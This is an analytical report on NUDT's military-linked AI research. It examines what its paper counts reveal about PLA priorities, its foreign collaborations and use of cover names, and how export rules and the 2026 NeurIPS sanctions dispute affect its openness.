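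The requests and the papers differ most on language. The requests include systems that use large language models to gather information from across the internet, while language processing was the smallest group in CSET's count of papers. Much of the difference may be due to timing, because the count stops in 2019 and ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The older papers are therefore not good evidence that the PLA has little interest in language models.

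Probasco and colleagues didn't count the PLA's requests by topic, because many were too vague or covered several tasks, so their study can't show whether the PLA wants radar recognition more than translation. Many requests were for small projects lasting three to six months, and the study has no evidence of which ones produced anything the PLA adopted. The PLA also published the requests partly to reach companies that hadn't worked with it before. It might have no reason to ask a company for something NUDT could already do well, so a subject missing from the requests could still be a priority.

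Translation is another difficulty. Probasco and colleagues point out that 目标检测, literally "target detection", can refer to ordinary object detection. It is the usual Chinese term for finding cars or pedestrians in a photograph, so searching NUDT's paper titles for "target" will turn up many papers unrelated to weapons.

### From papers to priorities

The papers themselves establish only which subjects NUDT's researchers publish on. Inferring the PLA's priorities from them also requires assuming that someone encouraged the researchers to work on those subjects and that this encouragement reflected what the PLA wants. Funding statements could help show whether anyone encouraged the work, but the infrared team thanks only the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a civilian funder. The radar teams thank the same foundation, the Ministry of Education and NUDT's own research fund, and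 one also thanks Hunan province. NUDT's fund is the closest to a military sponsor among these funders, though researchers may leave out grants that they aren't free to mention.

Murdick and colleagues defend the inference by arguing that much of the published work is consistent with Chinese military doctrine and activities. That standard is fairly easy to meet, because Chinese planners want AI for command, vehicles, surveillance and much else, and almost any engineering paper would fit a list that broad.

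Their case is stronger where a separate source supports it. They found that the PLA's Rocket Force published on navigation and target recognition, and in 2020 it ran a $1.1 million competition for AI that could recognize images for missile guidance. The competition shows that the force was willing to spend money on the problem, which the papers alone could not show. The procurement requests provide similar but less precise support for their claims about NUDT's work on radar and infrared images, because the requests don't show a link to NUDT's research.

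A published paper shows that someone at NUDT worked on a subject, but the absence of papers shows very little, because the most sensitive projects are the least likely to be published. Murdick and colleagues accept that their data are incomplete, yet they interpret small numbers inconsistently. They take the People's Armed Police's low output as a sign that more of its research is secret, but the low number of robotics papers as a sign that robotics gets less attention. Either explanation could apply to both, so it is safer not to rank subjects by their number of papers.

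Academic fashion is a more serious problem for the CSET count. Researchers everywhere choose topics that offer datasets, citations and grants, and computer vision was booming in the 2010s. Murdick and colleagues note that papers and patents from China as a whole show the same emphasis on vision. The 42 percent share for vision may therefore reflect the state of Chinese AI more than the military's choices.

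The recent radar papers suggest a way to tell research priorities from fashion. Training a model to fill in hidden parts of an image is a popular technique, and *SARATR-X-v2* cites many other groups that have used it on satellite or radar images. The choice of radar seems less a matter of fashion, because the NUDT team describes the model as a continuation of two earlier ones, SAR-JEPA and SARATR-X, and has kept to radar while its methods changed. A subject that a laboratory studies for years is better evidence of a priority, at least the laboratory's, than its use of a popular technique.

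Civilian universities also work on nearly all of these subjects. *STGBD-Net* (2025), on infrared small targets, came from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. *SeqCSIST* (2025), on separating infrared targets that are very close together, has authors at Central South and Nankai universities. *Clusterability-Based Assessment of Potentially Noisy Views for Multi-View Clustering* (2026) came from Dalian University of Technology. An analyst might easily have read a military motive into any of these papers if it had listed an NUDT affiliation.

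These subjects may still have military uses. Off-road driving, for example, also interests the American military. In *AlphaTruck*, a project of the University of Texas at Austin and a US Army laboratory, Mahesh, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a small self-driving truck for commercial and defense missions that drives over rough ground at 6 to 10 meters per second. Engineers in any large military would be expected to work on this problem, so NUDT's work on it is little evidence of China's particular priorities.

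Comparing each topic's share of papers at NUDT and at civilian universities would be more informative than listing NUDT's topics. Suppose radar and infrared images accounted for 20 percent of NUDT's vision papers and 5 percent of those at civilian engineering universities of similar size. Research fashion could not easily explain that gap, so military demand would be the most likely reason. CSET's study doesn't make this comparison, and its figures don't separate NUDT from the other PLA bodies in its category.

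## How open is NUDT's AI research, and who limits it?

NUDT is fairly open for a military university, judging by whether outsiders can find its research and whether its researchers say where they work. Any reading of its priorities depends on both. Its researchers mostly publish under its name, and they have written hundreds of papers with colleagues in Britain and the United States. But China's security forces have published most of their AI papers in Chinese, and secret work doesn't appear in any count. American rules limit what people can send to NUDT. They don't stop conferences from publishing its papers, although for four days in March 2026 it looked as if one conference would refuse them.

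### Language

Murdick and colleagues found 51,602 AI papers from 2010 through 2019 that military and police authors had published only in CNKI, and 3,734 that had appeared elsewhere, mostly in English. The 93 percent figure for Chinese-language AI papers comes from these totals. Across all subjects, the share in Chinese venues was lower, at 83 percent. The higher share for AI is a little surprising, since the leading AI conferences are all held in English.

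The English papers covered all but one of the 1,690 AI research clusters in which the security forces had papers in CNKI, plus 742 others. However, the 3,734 English papers were spread over more than 2,400 clusters, an average of about one and a half each, so an English-only reader would learn little more than that the work existed.

CSET found that PLA universities published more AI papers in English after 2017. This growth went further at the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven universities under China's industry ministry that work closely with the PLA. In 2018 they published slightly more AI papers outside the Chinese database CNKI (3,802) than in it (3,781). NUDT's English-language output may have grown similarly, but CSET's figures, which end in 2020, don't separate it from the other PLA universities. NUDT's place in ShanghaiRanking's AI table suggests that it now publishes a good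 deal in English, but doesn't show what share of its research that is.

Research published in Chinese is still public. It used to be slow and expensive for most foreigners to follow, but machine translation has made this much faster and cheaper.

### Foreign co-authors

The best-known European count of papers written with military-linked Chinese institutions is by the China Science Investigation, a joint project of European newsrooms. DW's *Are European academics helping China's military?* (2022) reports that the project found nearly 3,000 papers that researchers at European universities had written with such institutions, most notably NUDT. Papers by NUDT and British universities made up nearly half of them. At least 230 papers, dating from 2000 to early 2022, had German co-authors.

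Newer figures come from Strider Technologies, an American company that sells risk screening. It has published separate reports on the UK (*From Innovation to Weaponisation*), the United States (*From Innovation to Weaponization*) and, in May 2026, Australia and New Zealand (also *From Innovation to Weaponization*).

| Partner country | Papers with NUDT | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
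| United States | 756 | January 2017 to March 2025 | about 92 |
| United Kingdom | nearly 400 | 2020 to August 2025 | about 70 |
| Australia | 158 | 2020 to August 2025 | about 28 |
| New Zealand | 30 | 2020 to August 2025 | about 5 |

All of these figures include fields other than AI. Strider counted papers in science, engineering, mathematics and medicine, and the papers the European journalists counted ranged from AI and robotics to quantum research. The averages are probably a little low, because databases take months to add new papers.

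Strider's headline totals are much larger than its figures for NUDT and are easily confused with them. It found more than 8,000 joint papers by researchers in the UK and at "PLA-affiliated" institutes, a group that includes arms companies and the Seven Sons. NUDT accounts for less than 5 percent of those papers, and Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, for several times as many as NUDT.

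Strider also reports 2,680 instances of collaboration between NUDT and American organizations. Each instance pairs one NUDT author with one American author on a paper, so a paper with three NUDT and two American authors counts as six. The 756 papers with American co-authors average about 3.5 instances each. The number of papers is the better figure to quote, because the number of instances rises quickly as author lists get longer. Strider left out papers with twenty or more authors, which removes most large physics collaborations.

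A company that sells screening has an interest in making collaboration look dangerous. Some of the work also seems hasty, because the methods appendix in the British report still describes a search for American co-authors. But the counts are plausible, and anyone with a publication database could check them.

The available trend for AI alone covers China as a whole. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analyzed 1.4 million papers, told The Wire China that AI collaboration between China and the United States peaked in 2019. Strider mentions joint work by American institutions, NUDT and Beihang University on making visual intelligence systems more accurate. This is close to the image recognition research in NUDT's recent papers, but Strider doesn't say how many of these joint papers it found.

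Many of these partnerships began with a deliberate program of sending scientists abroad. According to Joske's 2018 report for ASPI, *Picking flowers, making honey*, NUDT had reportedly sent more than 1,600 scientists overseas as students or visiting scholars by 2013, including about a third of its doctoral students. NUDT seems to have sponsored only Communist Party members. Its graduate education specialists advised students to choose a foreign institution mainly for its relevance to their work in China.

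Joske found a paper by University of Manchester scientists and a visiting NUDT student that listed grants from the US Air Force and Navy among its funding sources.

### Do NUDT's authors say where they work?

NUDT scientists mostly disclose their employer. Joske identified two dozen new cases of Chinese military scientists who hid theirs when they traveled abroad, at least 17 of them to Australia. But most of the cover names in his report belonged to other institutions.

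| Name on the paper or application | Real institution |
|---|---|
| Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology | Rocket Force Engineering University |
| Zhengzhou Institute of Surveying and Mapping | PLA Information Engineering University |
| Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute | PLA Information Engineering University |
| Changsha Institute of Technology | NUDT |

The practice was common at the Information Engineering University. Authors claiming to be from the Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute had published more than 1,300 papers. Joske exposed the cover name partly through a paper that listed the author's real university in Chinese and the Zhengzhou institute in English.

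The evidence that NUDT has used a cover name is weaker. It consists of a 2002 article on a Chinese study-abroad agency's website, which gave NUDT's external name as the Changsha Institute of Technology and recommended using such names to avoid a visa refusal. NUDT says this was its real name in the 1970s, so researchers may have used it honestly on old papers. Joske concluded that NUDT no longer seemed to use it as cover.

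At a conference in Sydney in December 2015, nine of the 40 Chinese military scientists on the program gave the Zhengzhou surveying institute as their employer. Most of the others openly listed NUDT or a research institute of the arms maker Norinco.

NUDT has been less candid about its students. Joske quotes a document in which the university told students applying to foreign universities that they could leave military and political courses out of their academic records. A supervisor abroad might see NUDT's name and not realize that the applicant was a soldier. This has little effect on bibliometric data, because the students' papers still list NUDT's address.

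The US government's screening data list several other names for NUDT. Base, a website that compiles sanctions data, gives "Hunan Guofang Keji University", a partial transliteration of the Chinese name, and "Central South CAD Center". These names are listed for exporters to check and aren't evidence that anyone has published AI papers under them.

### Secrecy inside NUDT

NUDT itself sets the strictest limits on its openness. A German computer scientist who had supervised a student from NUDT told DW that people who work there aren't allowed to talk about their work. Yang Xuejun, the general who ran NUDT from 2011 to 2017, greatly expanded its foreign ties but warned that it had to manage military secrets carefully as it opened up.

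The PLA doesn't treat publication as the purpose of the research either. On 1 December 2026 its newspaper, PLA Daily, ran a tribute to Wang Ji, an NUDT professor who works on highly reliable software. In *“时代楷模”王戟同志先进事迹巡回报告综述* (张, 卫 and 许, 2026), one of Wang's doctoral students recalls him saying that the final aim of research is to generate combat power, not to publish papers. The article is propaganda, so it is better evidence of what the PLA wants its scientists to believe than of how NUDT decides what to release.

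### The Entity List

The US Commerce Department put NUDT on its Entity List in 2015. Joske attributes the listing to the role of NUDT's supercomputer program in nuclear weapons testing, rather than to the university's AI papers.

Exporters need a license to send listed organizations such as NUDT any goods, software or technology that US export rules cover. An American laboratory would need a license to ship NUDT a server full of advanced chips for a joint experiment, or to share unpublished controlled designs. But the listing doesn't prohibit Americans from writing papers with NUDT researchers or journals from publishing those papers.

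In 2019, after the Commerce Department listed Huawei, the IEEE stopped the company's employees from reviewing papers. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blog post on the later dispute, the department then clarified that its export rules don't treat peer review as a controlled service, and the IEEE lifted the restriction. NUDT is on the same list, so the same reasoning should apply to it.

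### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

NeurIPS ran into trouble over a different and much harsher list, the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Americans generally may not deal with anyone on it, or even provide them with a service. The American foundation that runs NeurIPS considers peer review, editing and publishing to be services.

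On 23 March, NeurIPS released a handbook for its 2026 conference, in which it said US law prevented it from accepting papers from "sanctioned institutions". It linked to a government search tool for finding these institutions, but neither the wording nor the link limited the ban to the SDN list.

The China Computer Federation responded on 25 March by asking Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it, in a statement reprinted in Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026). It also threatened to drop NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences, which would have made a paper there less useful to a Chinese researcher's career. Some researchers elsewhere objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore announced on 26 March that she wouldn't review for the conference that year, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws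 confusion, apology* (2026).

On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and announced that papers from the conference would no longer count as representative work in applications for its own projects. Baptista, a Reuters reporter, wrote that NeurIPS issued its correction soon afterwards. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, apologized, and explained that the tool covered far more restrictions than NeurIPS was legally required to follow. The timing suggests that the protests at least sped up the correction.

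The rule now excludes only people and institutions on the SDN list and those that NeurIPS reasonably believes represent or are affiliated with them. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page adds that it will consider submissions from institutions classed as "Non-SDN". (The page places OFAC in the State Department. It belongs to the Treasury.)

It is harder to tell whether the first version covered NUDT, because accounts of the link differ. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026) describes a database that included the Entity List, which would have covered NUDT. The Transmitter and *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* describe OFAC's own search tool, which covers the Treasury's lists. Base found no match for NUDT on the SDN list as of June 2026, and the other lists where it places NUDT are trade and research lists.

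| Version of the rule | Did it exclude NUDT? |
|---|---|
| 23 March, if the link included the Entity List | Yes |
| 23 March, if the link led only to OFAC's search tool | Probably not, though the wording was vague enough to worry NUDT's authors |
| 27 March onward, SDN list only | No |

NUDT's researchers could therefore submit papers to NeurIPS 2026, whose main meeting opens in Sydney on 6 December. The affiliations on the accepted papers will show how many did. A low number wouldn't prove that American rules had kept them out, because the Chinese boycott also gave them a reason to stay away. CAST kept its measures in place after the apology, and a Chinese scientist who had helped run the review process in earlier years told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look politically incorrect at home.

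The present rule could also change quickly, because NeurIPS's own policy would require it to exclude NUDT if the Treasury added the university to the SDN list. The law behind that policy is unsettled, since no court has decided whether peer review is a prohibited service. On a similar question in 2004, OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries.

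### Limits on money and travel

Governments have restricted collaboration more than publication, mostly through visas and grants. In May 2020 the United States suspended entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to military-linked universities. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that the foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, replaced case-by-case approval in July 2026 with a full ban on projects with restricted entities and their employees. NUDT is on the Entity List, so the ban probably applies to it. An American professor whose project has no federal money would face fewer obstacles to working with NUDT.

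Other countries restrict collaboration to different degrees. The UK doesn't prohibit collaboration with PLA institutes, according to Strider. Germany requires an export license for joint papers with dual-use applications, but it exempts basic research and lets researchers decide whether their papers have such applications. Australia has gone furthest toward controlling publication. Researchers there need approval before they share or publish certain military or dual-use technologies, including some in radar and advanced sensing. A joint Australian paper with one of NUDT's radar teams might well need approval.

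### Should foreign researchers stop working with NUDT?

The security case for restrictions is strongest on training. A visiting student learns which ideas failed, how to run the experiments and whom to ask for help, and very little of that appears in published papers. Joske found NUDT scientists who had worked on cloud computing with Australia's national research agency while using it for combat simulations. The host country gains little talent in return, since everyone NUDT sent abroad in recent years came back on time, or so the PLA claimed. Joske also thinks these scientists are unlikely to tell foreign colleagues about a breakthrough of military value.

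Chinese sources support part of this argument. A publication run by China's education ministry predicted that training NUDT students at Cambridge would greatly strengthen the country in national defense, anti-jamming for imaging and high-precision navigation. Such claims may exaggerate the benefits for a domestic audience, but they are good evidence of intent.

The danger of an individual paper is much harder to judge. The European journalists asked experts about a joint paper on estimating the depth of objects in images. One expert said it could help an adversary with poor images, but could also help outsiders confirm the existence of secret sites run by repressive governments. A German university defended another paper as basic research.

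The case for openness is strongest for finished papers. Once NUDT publishes a better way to recognize vehicles in radar images, American and European laboratories can use it too. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that it would be "a massive loss" if researchers retreated into national silos. Open papers also let outsiders watch the Chinese military. Murdick and colleagues counted papers by their authors' affiliations because they considered this the most direct public signal of an institution's research. If a conference refused NUDT's papers, outsiders would lose part of that signal, but NUDT's researchers could still read everyone else's papers.

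Excluding NUDT's papers from the main conferences might also make its researchers less honest about their affiliation. The study-abroad agency recommended a cover name because an applicant with a military affiliation could be refused a visa. Exclusion would give researchers a similar reason to leave NUDT's name off their papers, and foreign co-authors would then find it harder to know whom they were working with.

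Universities can refuse to train NUDT's students in radar or navigation without asking conferences to reject its papers. Even Joske, who wants much tighter controls, accepts that the benefits of some transparent, fundamental research may outweigh the risks. His example is the Daya Bay neutrino experiment, a multinational physics project that included NUDT. Strider recommends ending all joint work in science and engineering with PLA-affiliated institutes. Its evidence for such a broad ban is weak, because it counts joint papers and describes a few worrying ones but doesn't estimate how many of the rest had any military value.
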